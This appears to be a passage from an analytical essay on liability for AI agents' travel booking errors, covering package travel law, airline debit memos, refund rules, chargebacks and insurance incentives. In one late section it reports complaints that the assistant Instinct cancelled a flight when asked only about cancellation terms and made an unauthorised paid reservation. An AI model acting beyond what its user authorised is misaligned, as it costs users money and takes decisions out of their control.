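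Article 22 gives organisers the right to seek redress, but gives it to retailers only where they have taken on an organiser's duties, either under national law or because the organiser is based outside the European Economic Area. A travel agency that pays for a booking error as an ordinary retailer may have to rely on its contracts instead.

Organisers, too, can have trouble recovering losses from suppliers. The *Collective Commentary*'s chapter on Article 22 finds it unclear whether the right of redress overrides a contract that excludes it, and warns that suing a supplier outside the EU can be difficult. It concludes that traditional tour operators are best placed, because they agree terms with hotels before they offer a holiday. Organisers that act like travel agents are the most likely to have difficulty. An AI agent that assembles each trip on demand from available rooms and seats puts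 its deployer in this weaker position. If the deployer can't recover losses caused by suppliers, it has more reason to check what they send or to stop using the unreliable ones.

### New rules in Britain from 2027 and in the EU from 2029

Britain kept these rules after it left the EU. Regulation 28 of its package travel regulations repeats Article 21 almost word for word and makes it an implied term of every package travel contract. A traveller can therefore sue for breach of contract rather than in negligence, where courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

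*Directive (EU) 2026/1024 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since amended the EU's own law. Member states must adopt the changes by 29 September 2028 and apply them from 29 March 2029. The directive abolishes the category of linked travel arrangements because legislators found that it had complicated the law without evidence of real benefits for travellers. Article 21 no longer mentions these arrangements but keeps both grounds for liability and both defences. Some linked travel arrangements will become packages, but travellers who buy the others will lose the protection that Article 21 gives them now.

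Under the new definition, bookings on two linked websites form a package if the first seller sends the second any personal data that identify the traveller as a party to the contract, and the traveller books with the second within 24 hours. A telephone number or social media account may be enough, but an IP address is not. The old definition required the traveller's name, payment details and email address. HFW's *Revision of the Package Holidays Directive* predicts that more online bookings will therefore count as packages.

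An AI agent's chat messages can also turn two purchases into a package. Suppose a traveller is about to buy a flight and the agent offers to find her a hotel for the same trip. If the combination would not otherwise be a package, the agency must tell her clearly at that moment that she will not have package rights. If the agent omits this warning and she books the hotel at the same point of sale within 24 hours of paying for the flight, the agency becomes the organiser of a package. A notice that the software always displays would be safer than relying on the agent to give the warning or on an employee to read the chats.

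The amended directive also requires organisers to be easy to contact and able to respond efficiently to travellers in difficulty. They must acknowledge other complaints within seven days and give a reasoned reply within 60 days. These duties come closest to requiring a way for travellers to get errors corrected, though the directive does not say that a person must handle the requests. A supplier that cancels a service or fails to provide it must refund the organiser within seven days. This helps an organiser when a hotel cancels, but not when the organiser's own AI agent books the wrong room and the hotel holds it as requested.

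Britain's reform applies sooner, to contracts made from 6 April 2027, and goes further in one respect. According to Weightmans' *Package travel regulation reforms; a practical guide*, a customer who books two types of service in separate transactions during a single visit to a website or app will have bought a package. Griffiths, in *Revised Package Travel Regulations mark 'fundamental shift'*, notes that this will bring many booking platforms and airlines under the rules. In the EU, an agency can often avoid package status for such purchases by giving the warning. In Britain, by contrast, an agency whose AI agent books a flight and then a hotel in the same conversation should expect to be liable for errors in both.

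Britain will drop the other type of linked arrangement, in which one business refers the customer to another. The UK's *Government response to 'Package travel'* (2025) argues that this type gave consumers little protection, and that removing it would let small businesses such as bed and breakfasts recommend local activities without falling under the regulations. The reform also gives suppliers 14 days to refund organisers for services they cancel or fail to provide.

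Neither version of the EU directive specifically addresses AI assistants. CMS's *The EU Package Travel Directive is no longer really about package holidays* points out that it is therefore unclear who is responsible when an assistant combines a flight and a hotel into one recommendation, and suggests that regulators may look for the business behind the system that shaped the traveller's choice. That business is fairly easy to identify if an online agency deploys the assistant on its own website, but harder if the traveller uses her own assistant to buy a flight from an airline and then a room from a hotel. In that case, the airline has not sent her details to the hotel and neither has sold her both services, so she may have made two separate purchases with no organiser.

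### Single bookings and purely financial loss

Article 21 offers little to a traveller who buys only a flight or only a room. The directive covers only packages and linked travel arrangements, and it defines a trader by reference to the contracts it covers. It is therefore doubtful that the rule on technical defects extends to single services, although the statement in Prager's chapter that the rule on the booking process applies only to packages and linked arrangements might suggest otherwise. The directive also excludes business trips booked under a general agreement between a company and a travel agency.

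Much of what AI agents now book, including single hotel stays through Google's AI Mode, therefore falls outside Article 21. If an agent books only a room for a traveller who already has a ticket to Rome, and mistakenly books it in Florida, she has to rely on general contract and consumer law.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, will give the traveller little help because it does not cover purely financial loss. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It includes AI systems, and EUbusiness lists the harm it covers as personal injury, damage to property and damage to data. The traveller might have a claim against the developer if a faulty booking agent destroyed her holiday photographs,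 but she could not use the directive to recover the price of a room in the wrong Naples.

An agency that sells both packages and hotel rooms on their own therefore faces different liability for the same mistake. It has more reason to spend its reviewers' time on the packages, even if its AI agent makes more mistakes with the rooms sold on their own. It can also reduce its liability by selling only the flight and leaving the traveller to find a hotel elsewhere, but this does not make the hotel booking more accurate.

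## Charges on travel agencies: ticketing errors and refunds

An agency that sells a flight without other travel services is not subject to European package travel law, but the airline can still charge it for mistakes in the ticket. If the agency sells in the United States, it may also have to refund passengers when the airline cancels the flight. Agencies can prevent many ticketing mistakes by working carefully, but their employees' checks cannot prevent cancellations by the airline.

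### How an airline charges for a ticketing error

A debit memo is a charge that an airline sends to a travel agency for a ticketing, fare or refund mistake. The agency may have sold a fare whose conditions the passenger did not meet, kept too much commission or refunded too much. Airlines find such mistakes by auditing tickets after the sale. *Delta's Debit Memo Policy* (2024) makes travel agents responsible for accurate booking and ticketing, and reserves the airline's right to audit every transaction.

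Outside the United States, most agencies pay airlines through a billing system run by IATA, the airlines' trade association. IATA's *Resolution 850m* sets the procedure for debit memos. The airline has nine months from the passenger's last travel date to issue a memo, or from the refund if the mistake was in a refund, and it must give a specific reason. The agency then has up to 15 days to dispute the memo before it goes into the agency's bill, and the airline should settle any dispute within 60 days. If they still disagree, they can take the case to an independent commissioner with both sides' consent.

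Under the resolution, the agency owes the money "unless there is some justification to the contrary". This is close to strict liability for real ticketing errors, because the airline doesn't have to show that anyone was careless and the resolution has no exception for an agency whose employee checked the ticket.

The resolution does not protect American agencies, according to Travel Weekly's *Debit memo on hidden city ticketing invalid under IATA policy*. They settle with airlines through the Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC), a clearing house, and dispute memos through its Memo Manager software. According to Host Agency Reviews' *What is a Travel Agency Debit Memo?*, an airline can withdraw an agency's authority to sell its tickets if a memo goes unpaid. ARC offers arbitration, but the airline can refuse it, and only one dispute had gone to arbitration in 30 years. Under Air Canada's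 *Debit Memo Policy for Travel Agents*, an agency that waits until after billing to dispute a memo pays a $25 fee if the airline agrees to refund it.

Agencies can't prevent everything that leads to a memo. In Travel Weekly's example, a passenger buys a ticket with a connection because it costs less than a direct ticket to the connecting city, then leaves the airport there. The airline sends the agency a memo for the difference, though the agency may not have known what the passenger intended.

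### ARC's figures from 2013 to 2016

ARC's counts suggest that memos became less common after 2013. Travel Weekly reports one memo for every 249 tickets in 2013 and one for every 289 in 2014. ARC projected one for every 365 in 2015, based on the first nine months of that year. From 2013 to 2015, the share of tickets that led to a memo therefore fell by about 32%, from 0.40% to a projected 0.27%. The article reports a 46% reduction, but that figure is the increase in tickets per memo.

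The dollar figures are harder to reconcile. Travel Weekly gives $1 of memos for every $663 of tickets in 2013 and a projected $1 for every $733 in 2015. Host Agency Reviews gives $609 for 2015 and $577 for 2016. It describes the drop as good news, although a lower number means memos took a larger share of sales.

| Year | Tickets per memo | Ticket sales per $1 of memos | Average memo |
|---|---|---|---|
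| 2013 | 249 | $663 | $305 |
| 2014 | 289 | not reported | not reported |
| 2015 | 365 (projected) | $733 (projected), later $609 | not reported |
| 2016 | not reported | $577 | $269 |

The two ratios for 2015 may differ because airlines often send memos months after a sale, so a projection made in October would miss some that the later figure would include. If $609 is right, memos cost agencies about 9% more relative to sales in 2015 than in 2013, instead of about 10% less.

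The number of memos also casts doubt on the projection. McDonald, in *ARC Debit Memo Group To Focus on Standardization*, gives a total of 472,000 memos for 2013, which implies about 118 million tickets. At one memo per 365 tickets, the same number of tickets would produce about 322,000 memos a year. But Host Agency Reviews counts 389,506 by September 2016, and McDonald (2016), in *ARC Outlines Progress On Slaying The Debit Memo Demon*, reports that the number was holding steady. Unless ticket sales had grown enormously, the 2015 projection was too optimistic, and there may have been no lasting decline.

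The averages are rough too. McDonald's 2013 total of $169 million works out at $358 per memo, not the reported $305. ARC does not seem to have published comparable figures since 2016. The pandemic would have distorted them anyway, because it led to so many disputed card payments that ARC announced temporary relief for agencies (McCarthy, 2020, *ARC Promises It 'Will Not Hold Travel Agencies Liable' for Debit Memos*).

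Disputed card payments also explain part of the dollar figures. An airline that loses money to a chargeback may pass the loss to the agency in a memo. Chargebacks made up 7% of memos in 2013 and 13% in 2015, when they accounted for 32% of the dollar value. Some come from passengers who took the flight and then told the bank that the charge was fraudulent. McDonald notes in *ARC Outlines Progress on Debit Memo Front* that in October 2015 Visa began accepting airlines' passenger lists as evidence against such claims. Checking the fare a second time does not help against them.

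Even with these uncertainties, the figures show why agencies don't have a second person read every ticket. Memos cost an average of $1.22 per ticket in 2013, at one memo per 249 tickets and $305 per memo. Attentive reading costs $2.00 per ticket in the earlier examples, so it would lose money even if it prevented every memo.

### Shared codes, feedback and training

Airlines could charge agencies for errors throughout this period, so the charge alone can't explain any improvement. But agencies and airlines came to know more about the errors. In 2013 ARC brought airlines, agencies and reservation companies together in a working group. Its staff went through 44,000 memos in 2014 to find out their causes, which was difficult because each airline described errors in its own way. Some airlines had more than 500 reason codes. The group eventually reduced the list to 138.

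McDonald (2015), in *ARC to Publish Debit Memo Reason Codes Early Next Year*, explains that shared codes could help an agency discover that its staff need training on international fares, or help an airline discover that one of its fare rules is unclear. But ARC did not add the codes to its analysis software until January 2017, so they cannot explain the drop in memos in 2014 and 2015.

Feedback and training fit the timing of the decline better. Travel Weekly reports that United used data from Memo Manager to prepare training material for ten agencies, and that one agency wrote its own training modules and shared them with the group. These examples are not a controlled comparison, and some of the decline may have come from airlines charging less often. One airline rebuilt its whole process and then issued fewer memos and lowered its fees, which does not make tickets more accurate.

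The charge probably still mattered, since an agency that never paid for errors would have had little reason to attend the training. But agencies needed a specific explanation of each error to know what to change. When an AI agent makes the error, the deployer or developer could use a memo with a clear reason code as a labelled example of the mistake to correct the system.

But the explanation may arrive very late. If an AI agent issues 1,000 tickets a day and a fault affects one in 1,000, the agency could have about 270 faulty tickets by the time the first memo arrives nine months later. At $269 each, those tickets would cost the agency about $73,000. ARC's working group suggested a limit of 90 days from the sale for most memos, which would cut the cost to about $24,000. An agency that checks a small sample of its own tickets may find the fault sooner.

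### Automatic prices and the cost of changing them

Agencies also changed who issues tickets. According to Host Agency Reviews, the risk of debit memos is why host agencies keep novices off the global distribution systems, the reservation networks that agencies use to price and issue tickets. These systems are also hard to learn, and most airline tickets earn no commission. A novice can still plan a trip, but someone more experienced issues the ticket. The charges therefore affect whether an agent issues tickets at all, as well as how carefully the agent does it.

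Agencies rely heavily on software for prices. A distribution system can calculate a fare automatically, and that fare comes with a guarantee. But according to ARC, airlines can add conditions to a fare in free text, which the pricing tools of 2017 could not read. An employee who noticed such a condition could calculate the correct fare by hand, but the guarantee did not cover manual prices, and manual calculation introduced its own errors. If the employee accepted the automatic price instead, the agency might receive a memo for the missed condition.

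ARC reports that agencies generally preferred the automatic price, which led to fewer errors and memos overall. That is a sensible policy, but when an employee is right that the automatic price is wrong, correcting it makes the agency responsible for the price. Resolution 850m makes a similar distinction. When an agency uses an automatic price with "absolutely no manipulation", the ticketing system sends the airline an indicator showing this, which the airline must include in any later memo. The indicator does not cancel the charge, but it should help an agency argue that the error was not its own.

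### Charges for harmless slips

In Travel News' *Concerns mount over abuse of ADMs*, Otto de Vries, head of the travel agents' association Asata, says airlines also charge agencies large penalties for minor technical errors that cost the airline nothing. He adds that many airlines have hired outside auditors whose pay often depends on how many debit memos they issue. IATA told the publication that it does not validate memos or review airlines' ticketing policies. De Vries represents the agencies that pay these penalties, and he gives no figures for how common they are.

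If he is right, the charges lead to wasted checking. Suppose one ticket in 100 contains a wrong code that costs the airline nothing but brings a $50 memo. The agency would gain from spending up to $0.50 per ticket to prevent these errors, even though they do no harm. An AI agent tuned to produce as few memos as possible would likewise treat a harmless wrong code as seriously as a real $50 loss.

Small memos are often not worth disputing. British Airways' *Agency Debit Memos*, updated in April 2026, sets a minimum of £4 for each memo, except for recurring underpayments. Ten minutes of an employee's time would cost about as much as a £4 memo, so an agency may pay even when the airline is wrong. The exception for recurring underpayments matters more for software than for people, since a faulty program could undercharge by £2 on thousands of tickets.

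The system is also expensive to run. McDonald reported IATA's estimate in 2016 that airlines spent $150 million a year to settle $530 million of memos, or about 28 cents per dollar, not counting what agencies spent reading and disputing them. The charges need to prevent a fair number of errors to justify that expense.

### The Wenrix guarantee

Wenrix, which sells software for handling changes and refunds of airline tickets, offers to cover the cost of debit memos that its technology causes. Its chief executive, Amir Balaish, described the guarantee in a promotional article for PhocusWire in August 2026. He writes that one large online travel agency lets the software complete more than 93% of changes and refunds without human review, with 99.8% accuracy, and that language models can now read free-text conditions that older pricing tools could not. These are the vendor's claims about its own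 product, and Balaish does not explain how the company measured accuracy.

Taking the figures as given, the software gets one case in 500 wrong. If every error led to a memo of the average size in 2016, $269, the expected cost would be about $0.54 per case. Avoiding that cost would justify about 65 seconds of review per case by an employee paid $30 an hour, if she caught every error, or 52 seconds if she caught 80%, as the attentive reviewer in the earlier examples does. Reading the fare rules, the ticket and the proposed refund would surely take longer.

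| Share of cases wrong | Cost of each error | Expected cost per case | Longest review worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20 | $0.04 | 4 seconds |
| 0.2% | $269 | $0.54 | 52 seconds |
| 0.2% | $2,000 | $4.00 | 6 minutes 24 seconds |
| 1% | $269 | $2.69 | 4 minutes 18 seconds |

The first row uses Balaish's example of a $20 refund error, although the memo could also include an administration fee. At that size, human review is nowhere near worth its cost. The third row could be a refund for a large family, which an agency should still have someone read. The last row shows how much the result depends on the claimed 99.8%. If the real figure were 99%, four minutes of attentive review would just about pay for itself in an average-sized case.

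Because Wenrix pays for memos under the guarantee, the agency has no financial reason to review cases for them. Wenrix has a reason to make its software accurate, and it can spread the cost of each improvement across its customers, which Balaish says number over 60. The guarantee is also evidence of the software's accuracy, which customers might take months to judge for themselves. It costs Wenrix about $0.54 per case if the software is 99.8% accurate, but $5.38 if it is 98% accurate, so a vendor with poor software could not afford to offer it for long at a low price.

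The guarantee's value depends on its terms. Balaish mentions no limit on payments and does not explain who decides what caused a memo. If an employee changes the software's proposed refund and the airline objects, Wenrix could argue that its technology did not cause the memo. The agency would then have the same reason not to change the proposed refund as it has not to change an automatic fare.

Debit memos also reveal only the errors that cost the airline money. If the software refunds a passenger $20 too little, the airline loses nothing and sends no memo, and the passenger may never notice. Neither the agency's savings on memos nor the vendor's guarantee gives anyone a reason to look for underpaid refunds. An agency that drops human review because memos have become cheap should still check a sample of refunds for the passengers' sake, and it could be breaking consumer law if it doesn't.

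### Refunds for flights that the agency did not cancel

American agencies can face a different kind of charge when an airline cancels or significantly changes a flight: the passenger's refund. Under the Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024), the merchant of record must refund a passenger who does not accept an alternative. The merchant of record is the company named on the card statement, which may be the airline or the agency. A significant change includes arriving at least three hours late on a domestic trip or six hours late on an international one.

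If the agency is responsible for the refund, the airline must first confirm that the passenger is entitled to it. The agency then has seven business days to refund a credit card payment and 20 calendar days to refund other payments. It must pay even if the airline still has the money. Pestronk, a lawyer who writes for Travel Weekly, notes that this applies even if the airline goes bankrupt and never returns the money.

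The Federal Register's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections (2024 FAA Reauthorization)* (August 2024) requires airlines to transfer refund money to the travel agency "promptly" but sets no deadline. In 2023, the trade group Travel Tech told the Department of Transportation that agencies waited up to eleven days for airlines' systems to return refunds.

The department put the duty on agencies in response to two problems reported by Ruden (2024) in *DOT Imposes Unsustainable Refund Obligations on Travel Advisors*. Passengers had complained of chasing refunds between airlines and agencies during the pandemic, and airlines said they might not have the passenger's payment details. If the business on the card statement is responsible, the passenger knows whom to ask. Ruden objects that the airlines caused most of the delays by holding on to the money.

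The rule gives passengers a clear right, but it can't make cancellations rarer. In the earlier formula, x + p(x)L, the agency's spending on checking, x, doesn't affect the chance of a cancellation, p. The agency therefore minimizes its total cost by spending nothing on checking, however large the refund, L, is.

The agency can, however, change its fee, what it sells and who takes the payment. Suppose a ticket costs $500, 2% of tickets lead to a refund, and the airline repays the agency 30 days after the agency refunds the passenger. At 12% annual interest, the wait costs the agency about $0.10 per ticket sold. If one ticket in 1,000 is for an airline that collapses without repaying the agency, that adds $0.50 per ticket sold. The agency can add $0.60 to its fee, avoid airlines that seem financially weak or slow to pay, or stop selling flights. It can also let the airline charge the passenger's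 card directly, so that the airline is the merchant of record and owes the refund.

Many agencies already let the airline charge the card. Pestronk explains that agencies are usually merchants of record only when they organise trips that include flights or resell tickets as wholesalers. He predicted in 2024 that many more agencies would stop selling airline tickets, but it is unclear how many have. The average cost in the example is small, but many refunds can come due at once, and a small agency may not have the cash to refund a cancelled group trip.

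Nine members of the House of Representatives took up the complaint in July 2025 and asked the department to review the rule (Bonfiglio, 2025, *Congress Members Request DOT Review Airline Ticket Refund Rule*). An earlier bill, the Flight Refund Fairness Act, would have exempted small agencies. In a letter of 31 August 2026, Senator Rick Scott asked the department either to give airlines a firm deadline or to let agencies wait until they receive the money (Scott, 2026). A deadline for airlines seems better, because it would leave the passenger's right intact and put the cost of delay on the business that causes it.

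The department's recent and planned changes set no deadline for airlines to return money to agencies. Since December 2025 it has not enforced the refund requirement when an airline merely gives a flight a new number and rebooks the passenger on it. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) reports that the department has extended this policy to July 2027 and plans a rule that would narrow the definition of a cancellation. Eckert Seamans' *DOT Pauses Enforcement of Certain Refund Obligations* stresses that the other refund duties still apply.

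The agency does control how it handles refunds, so the rule can affect how much care it takes with them. An AI agent that promises a refund whenever a flight number changes would be following the 2024 definition but could promise money that the airline will not return. If the AI agent pays before the airline confirms that the passenger is entitled to a refund, and the passenger has accepted another flight, the airline may send the agency a debit memo. A fixed software rule that blocks refunds until the airline confirms them would prevent this more cheaply than having an employee approve each one. The deadline then gives the agency a reason to process confirmed refunds quickly, which software does well.

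### Fares sold by mistake

Sellers have more control over mistaken fares, such as a $1,000 ticket that a website offers for $10. A 2011 federal rule prohibited airlines and agencies from raising the price after a purchase. The Department of Transportation's 2012 guidance applied this rule to mistaken fares, so sellers had to honour them even if an airline's contract reserved the right to cancel.

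The Department of Transportation relaxed this in May 2015. Under its *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares*, a seller may cancel a ticket if it proves that the fare was a mistake, refunds the buyer and reimburses reasonable costs that the buyer incurred because of the ticket, such as a non-refundable hotel. The department was concerned about buyers acting in bad faith, since news of a mistaken fare spreads quickly online and thousands may buy before the seller corrects it. That February, some buyers had obtained very cheap United tickets by giving Denmark as their billing country. The department did not make United honour those tickets, partly because United had not marketed the fare in the United States.

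The relaxed policy was supposed to last only until the department issued a final rule on mistaken fares. United's contract still follows the same approach, as the earlier zero-fare example showed.

The change greatly reduces what a mistake costs the seller. If 500 people buy the $1,000 ticket for $10, honouring the fare costs the seller $495,000 in lost revenue. If the seller cancels instead, and 100 of those people have each booked a $200 hotel, it refunds the fares and pays $20,000 for the hotels. The $495,000 greatly overstates the harm, because most of it would have been a gain to the buyers. Sellers who had to honour such fares therefore had a reason to check prices more than was worthwhile, perhaps by having an employee approve every unusual discount. The $20,000 is closer to the loss the mistake causes, though it leaves out the buyers' wasted time.

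The relaxed policy also rewards sellers for finding mistakes quickly. Under the old approach, correcting the price limited further sales but didn't help with tickets already sold. Now a seller that cancels within an hour may owe very little, because few buyers will have booked a hotel by then. A program that alerts an employee when a fare drops far below its usual level would therefore be useful even after the first sales.

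Pestronk explained in 2015 that the same policy covers an agency that misquotes a fare. It probably also covers packages that include a flight. If an agency's AI agent sells a ticket for a tenth of the correct fare, the agency must either honour the price or prove the mistake and reimburse the traveller. An employee's approval of the quote does not remove that duty, and could make the mistake slightly harder to prove, because the airline or agency has to show that it never meant to offer the fare. A record of the correct fare at the time of the sale would help the agency more.

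## When the liable business does not bear the full loss

A travel agency that is liable for every error usually pays for only some of them. Let c be the chance that it has to pay for a given loss. The agency then chooses its spending on checking, x, to minimise

x + c·p(x)L

instead of x + p(x)L. If one wronged traveller in four claims successfully, a $300 error costs the agency $75 on average. An agency that bears every loss keeps adding checks until the last dollar prevents a dollar of loss. At c = 1/4, it stops when the last dollar prevents four dollars of loss.

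The table shows the invented agency's own cost per booking, with no review and with attentive review of the riskiest 10%.

| Losses the agency pays for | No review, 1% error rate | Selective review, 1% error rate | No review, 0.2% error rate | Selective review, 0.2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $3.00 | $1.76 | $0.60 | $0.51 |
| One in four | $0.75 | $0.59 | $0.15 | $0.28 |
| One in ten | $0.30 | $0.36 | $0.06 | $0.23 |

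At a 1% error rate, an agency that pays for a quarter of its errors still reviews the riskiest bookings, but the review gains it only $0.16 per booking, compared with $1.24 if it paid for all of them. It drops the review if it pays for fewer than about 14% of losses, or fewer than about 69% with the better AI agent. An agency with a claim rate between those two levels would therefore review bookings today but stop once the AI agent improves.

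Travellers who never claim may still take their business elsewhere. If three-quarters of wronged travellers never claim, a third of those leave, and each who leaves would have brought the agency $60 in profit, an error costs the agency another $15 on average. That raises its average cost per error from $75 to $90, which is still less than a third of the loss.

### Claims that cost more than they recover

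Suppose a claim takes a traveller three hours, her time is worth $30 an hour, and she has an even chance of success. A claim is worth her time only if she has lost more than $180. She has no reason to pursue a $40 resort fee that the AI agent failed to mention, even if hundreds of travellers paid it. Jake Moffatt spent months emailing Air Canada and then went to a tribunal for C$650.88 in damages. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its denials. If the same share of wronged travellers claimed, the invented agency would have no financial reason to review anything, at either error rate.

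Claim rates also affect which errors the agency looks for. If every traveller claims for a $100 error but only one in four claims for a $300 error, the $100 error costs the agency more on average. A room booked for the wrong night leads to a complaint at the hotel desk, while a refund that is $20 short may go unnoticed. A liable agency therefore has more reason to train its reviewers to spot wrong dates than short refunds.

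### Terms that limit what the agency owes

Morgan Lewis notes that booking terms often make the traveller responsible for reviewing confirmations and limit the company's liability to the amount paid for the service. For a free assistant, that limit would be zero. If the agency charges a $5 booking fee, its liability for a $300 error falls to $5. At a 1% error rate, errors then cost the agency at most $0.05 per booking, so no form of review in the earlier examples is worth buying.

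British law restricts these terms. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and its terms cannot exclude that duty or prevent a consumer from recovering the price she paid. A cap above that price may be valid, but it does not bind her if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. An agency that charges $5 for arranging a $300 room could argue that $5 is the price of its service. It would then have to defend the cap as fair, which looks difficult when its own AI agent caused a $300 loss.

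The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms (93/13/EEC) applies a similar test of imbalance and good faith. Its list of potentially unfair terms includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly. A term that makes the traveller check everything would probably fail in either system if the agency used it to excuse its own carelessness.

Even a void contract term can discourage claims. A traveller who reads that the agency owes her at most $5 may not know that a court would ignore the cap, and she is unlikely to pay a lawyer to find out. Regulators can therefore do more good by making businesses remove such terms than courts can by refusing to enforce them.

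### When each company refers the traveller to another

Some travellers also drop their claims when the hotel refers them to the booking platform and the platform refers them to its AI supplier. If 30% of claimants give up at each referral, 49% remain. Morgan Lewis recommends that the companies' contracts specify who handles claims and refunds, since a cap on liability does not establish "who must answer the phone".

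Contracts between the businesses affect the developer's incentives more than the agency's. According to New England Biz Law Update (2025), a legal blog, some AI vendors now disclaim all liability for losses from reliance on their systems' output, so customers sue the business that deploys the software. If the traveller recovers her money, the agency bears the whole loss and so has a full incentive to check the agent's work. The developer pays nothing, even though it could fix the fault for all its customers at once.

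### Card disputes over an agent's purchase

Disputing a card payment takes much less effort than suing, so it could make many small claims worth pursuing. But a dispute may be hard to win because the traveller usually did authorise the agent to pay.

Regulation E is the American federal rule on electronic transfers, including debit card payments. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, a consumer who gives another person her card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The commentary does not mention AI, but *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reaches a similar conclusion about a consumer whose AI agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Because she authorised the agent's access, the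 payment may not count as unauthorised.

Credit cards have separate federal rules, under which a customer can also dispute a charge for something the seller did not deliver as agreed. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that banks think a customer may still have to pay if an AI she authorised misunderstood her.

The traveller's chances of recovering her money depend on whose agent made the mistake. If an agency's own AI agent misread her request and the agency took the payment, she can argue that the agency did not deliver what she agreed to buy. If her personal AI assistant ordered the Florida room directly from the hotel, she can't make the same argument against the hotel, because it delivered what it sold.

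British law produces a similar division. University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2026) explains that a consumer who authenticates a payment is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI system chose the goods. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card issuer liable for a seller's breach of contract on many purchases priced above £100, but it does not help the consumer if the seller fulfilled the contract.

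Visa released rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes the main provision, under which the cardholder is responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require defined payment instructions and order confirmations kept for 120 days. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute code specifically for agents, and FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules.

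Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a blog post by a payment disputes company, gives a more favourable account. It reports Visa's confirmation that its zero-liability guarantee for unauthorised charges applies to payments started by AI agents. The guarantee should protect a traveller if a thief takes over her assistant, but it is much less clear that it applies if an assistant she authorised books a trip to the wrong Naples. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

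Some mistakes would be hard to dispute even with a complete record. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* borrows an example from lawyers at the firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route and within budget, but the connection leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The ticket is useless, although it satisfies every instruction she gave.

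A chargeback may also take the money from the wrong business, because it falls on the merchant, which in the Naples case could be the Florida hotel. TinyFish's *Four stories about the same purchase* notes that under Visa's rulebook the company providing the agent supplies the payment token and the instructions but has no role in authorising or settling the payment. A successful chargeback gives that company no direct reason to check bookings more carefully, unless it is also the merchant or has promised to reimburse the merchant. FBT Gibbons points out that there is no chargeback if the agent pays in stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, through a system such as Coinbase's x402.

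Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026) reports that five American banks, including PNC and Citizens, have changed their terms so that customers who authorise an agent on their accounts bear the losses from its errors. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The banks have a commercial motive too, because agents could move deposits that now earn nothing to better accounts. Albu cites an estimate that three of the banks would pay $47 billion a year more in interest if they had to pay 3% on such deposits.

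A customer who approves each payment might notice that the room is in Florida if the bank's screen showed the hotel's city. If the screen showed only a company name and an amount, her approval would prevent few booking errors but would still make the payment harder to dispute.

### Firms that cannot pay

Even if every traveller claims, a firm cannot pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a firm that could cause losses greater than its assets takes too little care, because it ignores the losses it could not pay. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise leave to its victims.

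A fault that affects many bookings could bankrupt an agency, though one misread request will not. Suppose a fault could spoil 2,000 bookings before anyone stopped it, at a total loss of $600,000. Suppose also that checking a daily sample of twenty bookings costs $60 a day, or $21,900 a year, and reduces the chance of this loss from 10% to 2% a year. The checks prevent an average of $48,000 in losses a year, so they are well worth their cost. But an agency with only $100,000 can lose no more than that, so the checks save it an average of only $8,000 a year, and it will not pay $21,900 for them.

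Under strict liability, an agency pays for the sample only if it has more than $273,750 to lose. Under a negligence rule that requires the sample, the threshold falls to $219,000, because an agency that checks the sample owes nothing for the remaining 2% chance of disaster. A negligence rule therefore gets somewhat poorer firms to take care, as Shavell found, provided the court can tell whether they did.

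The personal assistant Instinct is a useful test because it is new, has raised a lot of money and can already book travel and pay with its users' cards. Users send it requests by text message. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) names its owner as Spear Street Technology and puts its valuation at about $2.5 billion. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects several complaints. One user asked for a flight's cancellation terms, and Instinct cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles had to pay a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant reservation he had not authorised. These two complaints come from users' own posts on X, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

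BriefTea's *New AI app Instinct handles life admin by texting a phone number* reports that Instinct raised $250 million in August 2026. If Instinct still had all of that money, it could pay for more than 800,000 errors at $300 each, so scattered booking errors would not make it judgment-proof. But a fault that cost a million users $300 each would cause $300 million in losses, more than Instinct raised. Its valuation would give victims little extra protection, because investors would probably value the company at much less after such a fault.

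For now, the low chance of having to pay probably weakens Instinct's incentives more than a lack of money does. A $200 fee is a small claim, the user authorised the assistant, and any chargeback would fall on the restaurant. Direct Message News argues that the company's valuation is a bet that others will absorb the cost of its errors. The more often the company reimburses its users, the worse that bet is. Shavell's problem is more serious for a small agency, or for a developer with a popular app and almost no capital.

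### What insurance does to the incentive to check

Insurance lets a poor firm pay its victims, but it can also remove the firm's reason to be careful. The table continues the daily sample example and leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit.

| The agency's position | Yearly cost without the sample | Yearly cost with the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with $100,000 | $10,000 | $23,900 |
| Uninsured, with $1 million | $60,000 | $33,900 |
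| Fully insured, same premium either way | $60,000 | $81,900 |
| Fully insured, premium reflects the sample | $60,000 | $33,900 |

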